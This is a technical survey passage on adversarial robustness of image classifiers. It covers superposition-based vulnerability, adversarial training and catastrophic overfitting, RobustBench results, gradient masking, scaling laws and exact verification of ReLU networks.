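A network's hidden layer represents an image as a list of m numbers, or a point in m dimensions. If the layer stores each feature as a direction, at most m features can have mutually perpendicular directions. Networks often use more features than that. ResNet-18, for instance, separates the 1,000 ImageNet classes using a final hidden layer of 512 numbers. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition, and it forces some of the directions to overlap.

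Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a paper first posted in October 2025, argue that attacks exploit these overlaps. If feature j has direction v_j of length 1 and strength a_j, the layer holds the sum of all the a_j v_j. Reading out feature j gives

a_j + the sum over i ≠ j of a_i(v_i·v_j).

The second part, interference, is small on natural images if few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate features in unusual combinations.

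For example, suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores "cat" as (1, 0), "dog" as (0, 1) and "truck" as (−0.71, 0.71), and the classifier picks the class whose direction is closest to the layer's output. An image with evidence for only one class gets the correct label. An image with evidence of 0.7 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 0 for truck produces the output (0.7, 0.5) and is labelled "cat". Raising the truck evidence to 0.2 moves the output to about (0.56, 0.64), which changes the label to "dog".

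| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Logits before | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.14 |
| Evidence after | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Logits after | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

The label changes to "dog", although cat still has the most evidence. If there were three dimensions and the directions were perpendicular, the same change would raise only the truck logit.

In general, the best ℓ2 attack from class s to class t changes the evidence for class i in proportion to v_i·(v_t − v_s). Here the changes for cat, dog and truck are in the ratio −1 : 1 : 1.41, so the best attack on a cat changes the evidence for truck most.

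### The synthetic tests

Stevinson and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. Their linear network compresses the input into m numbers and computes k logits from them. The average cosine similarity between the perturbations that PGD found and the predicted direction was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, it was about zero.

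These figures are weak evidence for superposition. In a linear network, the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and PGD follows a gradient close to it whether or not the features overlap.

Varying the overlap is a better test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example that left the true class unchanged. With only 2 dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for 2 classes to 75.8% for 4, 31.0% for 6 and 11.1% for 8. The number of classes alone can't explain the drop, because a network with 10 classes in 5 dimensions had 87.2% robust accuracy. These results agree with the toy models of Gorton and Lewis.

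To study transfer, Stevinson and colleagues varied which classes tend to have evidence at the same time. They expected networks to arrange features that often occur together so that those features interfere with each other as little as possible. More strongly correlated data would then leave fewer possible arrangements. The table compares networks trained from different random starts, with 6 classes in 2 dimensions. Similarity is the correlation between two networks' patterns of overlap.

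| Evidence in the training data | Similarity of overlaps | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each class | 0.18 | 5% |
| Active in pairs of classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Classes in a ring, with neighbours often active together | 0.92 | 98% |

The result in the last row holds because rotating all the directions in a layer together leaves every product v_i·v_j unchanged. Two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation therefore have the same best attack.

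### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, and inserted a narrow layer of m numbers before the logits. For each successful attack, they computed the perturbation's first-order effect on each class's logit and compared these effects with the overlaps between the class directions in the final layer. They excluded the original and new classes because those would match automatically. One attack that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps.

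On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.89 with m = 2 and fell to 0.16 with m = 10. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with m = 20 to 0.34 with m = 100. The narrowest transformer classified only 58.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but ResNet-50 networks with accuracy above 94% showed the same trend.

Some of this trend would appear even if the overlaps didn't guide the attack. A successful attack must push the hidden layer roughly from one class direction towards the other. A random push within 90 degrees of that direction has an average cosine similarity with it of 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.26 in ten. This rough baseline suggests that the 0.89 reflects a real effect, but much of the decline comes from the number of dimensions.

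The effect can also arise without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with increasing amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance in the hidden layer fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

However, widening the narrow layer barely improved robustness. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, robust accuracy was 11.5% with m = 2 and 13.8% with m = 10, where the class directions no longer have to overlap. Stevinson and colleagues use this result to rule out reduced capacity as the cause of the vulnerability. It also shows that overlap between the class directions isn't the main cause in these networks, although features may still overlap in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

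### Rival explanation or mechanism

Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as a complement to the feature account, but the two accounts lead to different predictions. In the feature account of Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is fragile because a small change to the image can reverse it. In the superposition account, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other directions it overlaps.

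The synthetic transfer results favour superposition on this point. All the networks had to use the same evidence to solve the task, yet only 5% of attacks transferred between networks that arranged their features differently. So for attacks to transfer, networks must both share features and store them in similar ways.

The relabelling experiment favours the feature account. In the example with three classes, the best attack on a cat adds more truck evidence than dog evidence. A new network trained to label the attacked image "dog" would learn that truck evidence indicates a dog, which is wrong for natural images. Attacks that work mainly through overlaps should therefore produce poor training data, but new networks trained on the perturbed and relabelled CIFAR-10 images classified 63.3% of natural test images correctly.

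Superposition may cause some of the bugs. An overlap between features that is peculiar to one network would produce attacks that fool only that network, and new networks trained on them would learn nothing useful, as with Nakkiran's attacks. If many networks shared the overlap, the attacks would transfer, but new networks would still learn little from them. Crawford and colleagues' measure relies on transfer, so it would count these shared attacks as attacks on features of the data. Researchers could test whether such attacks exist by relabelling adversarial examples from the synthetic task and training new networks on them.

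## Training on adversarial examples: results, failures and costs

Ordinary training encourages a network to use any pattern that predicts the label, however fragile. Adversarial training attacks each image before the network learns from it, so patterns that the attacker can reverse no longer help. Among defences without a proof of robustness, it has held up best under independent attack. However, it requires a lot of computation, can fail abruptly when trainers try to reduce that computation, and lowers accuracy on natural images.

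### The objective and the loop

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max of L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. Mądry and colleagues put adversarial training in this form, and the usual program follows it directly:

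1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the current weights to find a perturbation δ.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, treating δ as a constant.
4. Take one step against that gradient, discard the perturbations and start again.

The program has to recompute the perturbations each time the weights change. A network trained on a fixed set of attacked images could learn to classify those images correctly but still misclassify new ones.

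In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) give ten PGD steps of size 2/255, within a budget of 8/255, as typical settings for CIFAR-10. They put the compute for one such training step at nine times that of an ordinary one. A rough count gives about 8.7 times. An attack step needs no weight gradients, so it takes about two thirds of the compute of an ordinary training step, and ten of them take as much as about 6.7 ordinary steps. The weight update then uses both the attacked and the natural images, which adds the equivalent of 2 more.

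Bartoldson and colleagues need the natural images because they train with the TRADES loss, which is the cross-entropy on the natural image plus β times a measure of how far the attack moves the predicted probabilities. A larger β makes the predictions more stable under attack but lowers accuracy on natural images. They set β to 5.

### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 treats the worst perturbation δ as fixed, even though it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, gives conditions under which δ can be treated this way.

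Let φ(θ) be the maximum of L(θ, δ) over a closed and bounded set of perturbations δ, where L and its gradient ∇L with respect to the weights θ are continuous. As the weights move in a direction h, φ changes at a rate equal to the largest value of h·∇L(θ, δ\*) over all perturbations δ\* that attain the maximum. If only one perturbation attains it, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of L with δ\* held fixed.

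A linear classifier with labels y = ±1 shows this in closed form. Ignoring the pixel range, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation is −yε·sign(w), and it reduces the margin from y(w·x) to

y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁.

The gradient of this expression with respect to w is yx − ε·sign(w). Holding the perturbation fixed and differentiating y(w·(x + δ)) gives the same gradient, in the form yx + yδ. For this classifier, adversarial training amounts to subtracting ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights from every margin.

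### Ties and imperfect attacks

Mądry and colleagues concluded from the theorem that a small enough step along the negative gradient at any worst perturbation reduces the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. If several perturbations tie for worst, a step that lowers the loss at one of them can raise it at another, so the worst-case loss can rise however small the step is.

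The linear classifier has such ties whenever a weight is zero, because changing that pixel then has no effect on the loss. Suppose w_i = 0, yx_i = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. The pixel contributes 0.1w_i − 0.3|w_i| to the worst-case margin, which is highest at w_i = 0, so the weight should stay at zero. But PGD gets no gradient for this pixel and leaves its perturbation δ_i at the random starting value. If yδ_i = 0.3, the perturbed pixel times y is 0.4, so training raises the weight, and each unit of increase lowers the worst-case margin by 0.2. If yδ_i = −0.3, the product is −0.2, so training lowers the weight, and each unit of decrease lowers the worst-case margin by 0.4.

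Latorre and colleagues base their remedy on the theorem's actual statement. It collects several strong perturbations and looks for a direction that lowers the loss at all of them, by stepping against the shortest weighted average of their gradients. In the example, some weighted average of the gradients is zero, so the correct step is not to move.

Minimising a maximum tends to produce exact ties, because the optimiser lowers the highest peak until another is level with it. Mądry and colleagues' 100,000 PGD runs per image ended at many distinct points with nearly the same loss. Even so, the practical damage seems limited. Latorre and colleagues' method gained robustness faster early in training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of each layer's outputs). Plain PGD training did better for the usual networks with ReLU and batch normalisation,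 and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why.

The theorem also requires the true maximum, which PGD isn't guaranteed to find. Mądry and colleagues answer that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it, so the training step improves the worst case in that region. This is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement against perturbations elsewhere in the allowed budget.

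Mianjy and Arora's *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023) proves a guarantee that covers both the inner attack and the training of the network. It applies to two-layer networks of any width, starting from any weights. The main change is to the attacker's loss. The usual logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−z)) for margin z, is almost flat when the network is confidently right, with a slope of about 0.00005 in size at z = 10. Mianjy and Arora reflect it through the origin to get −log(1 + exp(z)), whose slope at z = 10 is almost exactly 1 in size, so the attack can make progress from any correctly classified point. With this loss, they show that the inner PGD converges, and they bound the number of training steps needed for robustness. However, the end-to-end result assumes that a linear classifier could separate the data, which is far from true of photographs of cats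 and dogs.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The attack takes most of the computation in adversarial training, so replacing PGD with a single FGSM step makes training faster. This often works for a while, but then the network's accuracy under PGD falls to zero, sometimes within a few hundred updates, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

FGSM tests one point per image, a corner of the permitted box. The network can satisfy the training objective by getting that corner right and bending the loss in between. Suppose that at a distance of t levels along the FGSM direction, the loss is

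0.1 + t(8 − t)/5,

for t from 0 to 8. The gradient at the image points uphill, FGSM jumps the full 8 levels, and the loss there is 0.1, the same as at the start. The training program concludes that the image is safe. PGD with steps of 2 levels reaches a loss of 2.5 after one step and 3.3 after two. With ten classes, any cross-entropy above 2.3 guarantees a wrong label. The network has in effect learned to mask its gradients from the one attack it trains against.

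In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) compare four single-step methods on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, a common design for this purpose. RS-FGSM starts the step from a random point in the box. N-FGSM uses stronger noise and doesn't clip the result back to the budget. The paper's own method, ℓp-FGSM, changes the shape of the step. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three training runs.

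| Budget | FGSM | RS-FGSM | N-FGSM | ℓp-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 61.58% | 54.85% | 59.81% | 62.12% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 35.77% | 41.65% | 42.43% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 30.17% | 32.13% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 22.50% | 25.89% |

Plain FGSM training works at a perturbation size of 4/255 but fails at 8/255. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this failure. At 8/255, the FGSM-trained network classified 84.89% of natural images correctly, more than any of the other three networks. FGSM training also failed on ImageNet at 6/255, where robust accuracy was 0.08% and natural accuracy was 48.55%.

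The paper reports 35.77% accuracy under AutoAttack for RS-FGSM at 8/255, but a second table gives the method 0.00% under 50-step PGD at the same budget. A network that PGD defeats completely can't keep that accuracy under AutoAttack, and the natural accuracies also differ (83.61% and 80.14%), so the tables must describe different training runs. RS-FGSM is probably barely stable at this budget and collapses under some training schedules.

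### Why the norm of the step matters

Mehouachi and Jabari noticed that training with ℓ2 steps doesn't collapse. Their explanation concerns how evenly the gradient is spread over the pixels. They measure this with

(|g_1| + … + |g_d|)² / (g_1² + … + g_d²),

which they adapt from the participation ratio of quantum mechanics, a measure of how localised an electron is. Here it measures roughly how many pixels contribute to the gradient. Divided by d, it is the squared cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector. For g = (6, −3, 2), the ratio is 2.5 out of a possible 3 and the angle is 25 degrees. For g = (6, −0.3, 0.2), the ratio is 1.2 and the angle is 51 degrees. In the second case the sign step spends most of its movement on pixels that barely matter, and whatever the gradient says about them may be noise.

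In their experiments, the ratio dropped sharply just as the collapse began. Their method therefore computes the ratio for each image and uses it to pick a norm between ℓ2 and ℓ∞, moving towards ℓ2 when the gradient is concentrated. It then takes the best linear step for that ℓp norm. This adds about 2% to the computation needed for FGSM training.

The method works, but this doesn't establish that concentration causes the collapse, because lowering p at the same ε also shortens the perturbation. In 3,072 dimensions, a step with p = 32 has at most 78% of the ℓ2 length of the FGSM step, and one with p = 16 at most 61%. Shorter steps are safer anyway, as the 4/255 row of the table shows. Separating the two explanations would require changing the shape of the step while holding its length fixed.

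Single-step training has also since improved on the figures of 36% to 42% at 8/255. Pan and Yao published a benchmark in 2026 that trains many fast methods under one protocol. Within it, Mehouachi and Jabari report 49.62% under AutoAttack for a version of their method with a noisy start and an added term that rewards consistent predictions. The best single-step methods in the benchmark were within half a point of this result.

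A separate, milder problem called robust overfitting affects multi-step training too. If training goes on too long, robust accuracy slowly declines on test images while it keeps rising on training images. Mehouachi and Jabari saw this, with no sudden collapse, when they trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data). Stopping training early mostly prevents it.

### The RobustBench scores

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the natural accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with that of undefended networks. The table shows the most robust model in each category and the category's average loss of natural accuracy.

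| Dataset and budget | Models | Best model: natural | Best model: robust | Mean gap to best undefended model | Mean gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 7.7 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

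Accuracy under attack has improved considerably on CIFAR-10. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2018 had 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack. The best accuracy under AutoAttack had reached 71% by 2023 and rose to 75.28% in 2024. The newest model on the leaderboard is from 2024, so later work may be missing.

The gap to the best undefended model overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the models also differ in architecture and training data. On ImageNet, the comparison is with CoCa, which reached 91.0% after training on billions of additional images. Bunzel gives the same 91.0% as the best result without extra data, so that category evidently included models trained on extra data.

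The last column is more informative because it covers only models whose exact architecture has a published undefended accuracy. That leaves 41 of the 98 models in the first row and just 9 and 10 in the next two. The ImageNet baselines come from an old training recipe, though, and a modern one would widen the gap. The average model seems to lose around 8 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The best models lose less. The record holder on CIFAR-10 is 5.9 points below the best undefended network, and MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, is only 4.3 below.

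The model of one reliable feature and many weak ones predicts some loss of accuracy like this, but the leaderboard can't show how much of it is unavoidable. At least part of the loss came from the training methods, because it has shrunk over the years while the data stayed the same.

### The record model and gradient masking

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) produced the top entry in all four categories. It takes a network that someone else has already trained adversarially and inserts an operation before every activation function. For each channel (one of the feature maps that a layer computes), the method measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images. The operation replaces any value within ασ of μ with μ and leaves all other values unchanged.

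With μ = 1, σ = 2 and α = 0.25, for example, everything between 0.5 and 1.5 becomes 1. The idea is that values near the mean are common and so carry little information, but an attacker can still combine the effects of many small changes to them. On the strongest CIFAR-10 network, from Bartoldson and colleagues, the operation lowered natural accuracy from 93.68% to 93.63% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%.

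An operation like this is suspect because it is another staircase, with zero slope inside the band and jumps at the edges. In the example, an attack that moves a value from 1.3 to 1.45 achieves nothing, but one that moves it from 1.45 to 1.55 changes the output by 0.55. The operation therefore suppresses some small changes and magnifies others, and the gradient does not show which. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it masks gradients, and they ran two tests on a ResNet-18 trained with PGD to see whether the gain is real.

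| Attack | Without the operation | α = 0.20 | α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 49.12% | 50.37% | 51.36% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 57.37% | 60.30% | 61.52% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 51.56% | 53.89% | 55.50% |
| Best adaptive version of the same PGD | 51.56% | 53.56% | 55.26% |

The adaptive attack adds a penalty for changing any value that lies inside a band on the natural image, which steers the perturbation towards features that the operation lets through. The attack recovered only about 0.3 points.

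These results are encouraging but not conclusive. Square Attack doesn't need gradients, so masking can't explain why it does worse against the modified network. But it is a weak attack here, leaving accuracy about 8 points higher than Auto-PGD does even on the original network, so its failure is little evidence that the strongest attack would fail too. The adaptive attack avoids the blocked features, but an attacker might do better by pushing them over the edge of the band. Neither test uses BPDA, the standard remedy for a step with no useful slope.

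Other evidence also suggests that the masking is mild. If the values in a channel follow a normal distribution, a band with α = 0.2 covers only 16% of them, so most of the gradient gets through. When Amini and colleagues applied the operation to a ResNet-18 without adversarial training, Auto-PGD still reduced its accuracy to 0.01% or less at 8/255. If the operation had hidden the gradient thoroughly, the measured accuracy would have been much higher and misleading.

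Both tests used the small network, not the record model. The record model's 75.28% is therefore an upper bound, like any AutoAttack figure, and there is particular reason to think a tailored attack might lower it. The underlying network's 73.71% is safer to rely on.

### Scaling up

Bartoldson and colleagues asked in 2024 whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, which came from generative models of varying quality. They then fitted the worst-case loss with a formula borrowed from research on language models:

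L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains no matter how large N and D become. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

With good synthetic images, the best way to use ten times more computation was to make the network about 3.6 times larger and the dataset about 2.7 times larger. With the poorest images, more data helped less, and it was best to make the network 5.4 times larger and the dataset 1.9 times larger. Bartoldson and colleagues applied these rules to train a network on 300 million synthetic images and raised the record by about 3 points to 74%.

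The same formula implied that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Getting close to that level would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what the record network needed. Extrapolating that far makes the forecast very sensitive to the form of the curve, and a better training method would shift the curve itself. I think the forecast is strong evidence that scaling the 2024 recipe won't solve the problem, but weak evidence about where the ceiling is.

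To interpret the ceiling, they showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that people also score about 90% on the attacked test set. They think the other 10% of the images no longer fit their original labels, such as an image of a horse that people no longer labelled a horse. If that is right, about 10 of the network's 26 points of error come from images that no classifier should be expected to give their original labels.

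This result casts some doubt on the usual assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the true class. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and some are hard to recognise even before an attack. Images of different classes in the dataset are further apart than twice the budget, but an attacked image can become ambiguous without resembling another test image. The study is limited evidence about people because it was small and its attacks targeted a network. The 90% therefore measures how well those attacks transfer to people, and an attack aimed at human vision might do more damage.

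Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied scale under a very different threat model in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 vision models on visible changes of any size, such as geometric masks, corruptions and changes of artistic style. The attacker's success rate was about 3 points lower with ten times more training data and about 13 points lower with ten times more parameters. The larger models also tended to be trained on more data, so these two trends overlap. The results can't be compared with those at 8/255, but they too suggest that adding data alone improves robustness slowly.

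### Why robustness takes more data

Robust networks resist attacks far better on their training images than on new ones. Before Amini and colleagues modified it, one leading CIFAR-10 network had 93.44% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD on the training set and 73.87% on the test set. Its natural accuracy, measured without an attack, was 99.15% on the training set and 93.27% on the test set. The gap between training and test is about 20 points with an attack and 6 without, so the network's robustness generalizes less well than its natural accuracy.

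Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues explained how this could happen in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). In their main example, an image of class y = ±1 is yμ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate, where the entries of μ are typically of size 1. The learner estimates the unknown μ by multiplying each training image by its label y and averaging the results. It then labels a new image by the sign of the image's inner product with this estimate, w.

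The table gives approximate accuracies for a linear classifier, calculated from the formulas with d = 3,072, σ² = 18 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5.

| Training examples | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 2% |
| 3 | Over 99.99% | 40% |
| 5 | Over 99.99% | 80% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 99% |

A single training example is enough for near-perfect natural accuracy, even though the noise in each coordinate is more than four times the signal, because the noise in w cancels out over thousands of coordinates when the classifier scores a natural image. An attacker, however, can shift the score by 0.5 × |w_i| in every coordinate, whether that weight reflects signal or noise. More training examples shrink the noisy part of each weight, which reduces the total shift the attacker can produce.

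One training example is enough for ordinary accuracy even when the noise variance σ² grows in proportion to √d, where d is the dimension. Schmidt and colleagues prove that at this noise level, any learning algorithm given fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples has robust accuracy little better than a coin toss. The number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows with dimension. This limit comes from the information in the examples, so neither a different architecture nor more computation can overcome it.

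How far this result carries over to images depends on the data. In a second model, where each pixel is either −1 or 1, rounding the pixels first removes the attacker's influence, so robust learning needs hardly any more data than ordinary learning. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which makes them closer to this second model. That may be why robust accuracy reached 90% on MNIST years before it reached 75% on CIFAR-10. Adding millions of synthetic images to the training data helps on CIFAR-10, which also fits the theory, although those images may help in other ways too.

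### Why it may take more parameters

Robustness may also require a larger network. A network can fit n arbitrary labels with roughly n parameters, but *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that fitting them smoothly takes about nd parameters, where d is the dimension of the input.

Smoothness here means a small Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the output can change relative to a change in the input. Scale the inputs to a length of about 1. Suppose that they obey a concentration property like that of the Gaussian, that the labels contain some noise, and that a network with p parameters fits the n training labels more closely than the noise level allows without memorising. Then, apart from logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

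√(nd/p).

With p = n and CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, that is about 55. Only when p reaches nd does the bound fall to about 1.

The proof is a counting argument. By concentration of measure, a function with Lipschitz constant L that is fixed before seeing the data is nearly constant over the inputs. At a random input, it differs noticeably from its average with probability about exp(−d/L²). To match n noisy labels, it must do so at a fixed share of n independent inputs, which has probability about exp(−nd/L²). A family of networks with p parameters contains, for this purpose, about exp(p) different functions. For one of them to match the labels, p must be at least of order nd/L², so L must be at least of order √(nd/p).

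CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. A ResNet-18 has around 11 million parameters, and the largest network in the scaling study had 316 million. The theorem may not explain why robust networks are so large, because it does not specify its constants and the relevant d may be much smaller than 3,072, since images vary in far fewer independent directions.

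The law also applies only to networks that memorise noise. For 300 million synthetic images, nd is almost 10^12, about 3,000 times the number of parameters in the largest network in the scaling study. The networks in that study mostly saw each synthetic image once and had little chance to memorise its label, so the theorem doesn't imply that they needed that many parameters. For networks that do memorise, having enough parameters makes a smooth solution possible but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The theorems on implicit bias give examples where training converges to a fragile solution instead.

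## Exact verification and certified bounds

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a lower bound requires a proof. In the earlier example, an attack left 500 of 1,000 test images correctly classified. Suppose a researcher then proves that 380 of those images keep their label under every permitted perturbation. The true robust accuracy is then between 38% and 50%. The 12-point gap comes from the other 120 images, whose robustness is unknown because both the attack and the proof method failed on them.

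*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a failed proof is as inconclusive as a failed attack, because a loose proof method can fail on a robust input.

### Searching over on and off units

Once we fix which ReLU units are on and which are off, the network is linear, so linear programming can find the lowest possible margin. An exact verifier does this for every combination of on and off units that the permitted perturbations can produce.

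Take a made-up network with two pixels and two hidden units:

h_1 = max(0, x_1 + x_2), h_2 = max(0, x_1 − x_2 − 0.1), margin = h_1 − 2h_2 − 0.1.

At the image (0.5, 0.3), the margin is 0.5, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1. The first unit's input stays between 0.6 and 1.0, so the unit is always on. The second unit's input ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, so the unit can be on or off, which leaves two cases.

- If the second unit is off, the margin is x_1 + x_2 − 0.1, and its lowest value is 0.6.
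- If the second unit is on, the margin is −x_1 + 3x_2 + 0.1, and its lowest value is 0.1, at (0.6, 0.2).

The margin never falls below 0.1, so no permitted perturbation changes the label.

A network with n undecided units can have up to 2^n cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system that had 300 ReLU units each, which allows up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. The program avoids most of them by splitting on a unit only when necessary.

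Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each undecided unit a variable a that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If the unit's input t lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ t, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ t − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces h to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces h to equal t. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into an ordinary linear program whose lowest margin is never above the true one. If that margin is positive, the proof is complete without splitting. This happens for the two-pixel network, where the linear program gives the exact answer, 0.1. If the margin is negative, the solver fixes one unit in each of its two states and repeats the calculation for each.

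The running time depends mainly on how many units are undecided. Tjeng and colleagues verified two MNIST networks, each with 4,804 units. The first, trained to optimise a provable bound, had 121 undecided units per image on average, and verification took 3.5 seconds per image. The second, trained on PGD examples, had 546 undecided units, and verification took 136 seconds. The solver ran out of time on some images, so the second network's robust accuracy is known only to lie between 92.79% and 95.79%.

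Exact verification still takes a lot of computation. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used cluster nodes with four H100 GPUs each to verify networks for images no larger than 64 × 64 pixels.

### Why a fast exact method is unlikely

Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. It is easy to check a proposed input by running the network, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also give fast methods for many famous problems that have no known one.

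One of these problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The proof turns the list into a network. Each variable becomes an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not c" becomes 1 − c. For a clause with entries q_1, q_2 and q_3, the network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − q_1 − q_2 − q_3),

which is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 otherwise. These outputs add up to the number of clauses exactly when the input satisfies all of them.

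Inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the proof has to exclude such values. The expression that Katz and colleagues print for this doesn't work, because it accepts an input of 0.5. A simple fix is to have the network subtract x − max(0, 2x − 1) from the total for each variable x. This function is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so the total reaches the number of clauses only when every input is 0 or 1. Deciding whether the total can reach that number is also an attack problem, in which an attacker starts from a uniform grey image and tries to raise one output to a given level with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5.

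NP-completeness concerns the worst case. On the MNIST network with 121 undecided units, the solver settled more than 95% of the images without splitting on any unit.

### How many adversarial examples PGD misses

Exact verification is the most direct test of an attack because it finds the adversarial examples that the attack missed. The table gives results from Tjeng and colleagues, converted from error rates. Each network was designed for roughly the budget shown. The last column gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, counting only images that the network classifies correctly without an attack.

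| Network | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 12% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2/255 | 51.77% | 49.80% to 50.16% | 15% to 18% |
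| CIFAR-10, residual | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.40% to 22.71% | 18% to 23% |

PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was within about 2 points of the true value in most rows, but it was almost 10 points too high at the largest budget. PGD most often failed to find an adversarial example when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the permitted region. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network could therefore appear robust when tested with PGD if training pushed its adversarial examples to just inside the budget.

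The analysis of the missed images used PGD with a single random start, so PGD with restarts would probably have missed fewer. AutoAttack, which is stronger, missed at most 0.64% of the images on the MNIST network described earlier. Most of the networks in the table were also trained to be easy to verify. This comparison would matter most for the networks with the highest accuracy under attack, but they are far too large to verify exactly.

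### Interval bounds

A method that requires less computation passes a range of possible values through the network, one layer at a time. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses each input's lowest value if its weight is positive and its highest value if its weight is negative. ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. For the two-pixel network, this calculation can be done by hand.

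| Quantity | At the image | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x_2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| x_1 + x_2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| x_1 − x_2 − 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| h_1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| h_2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Margin | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

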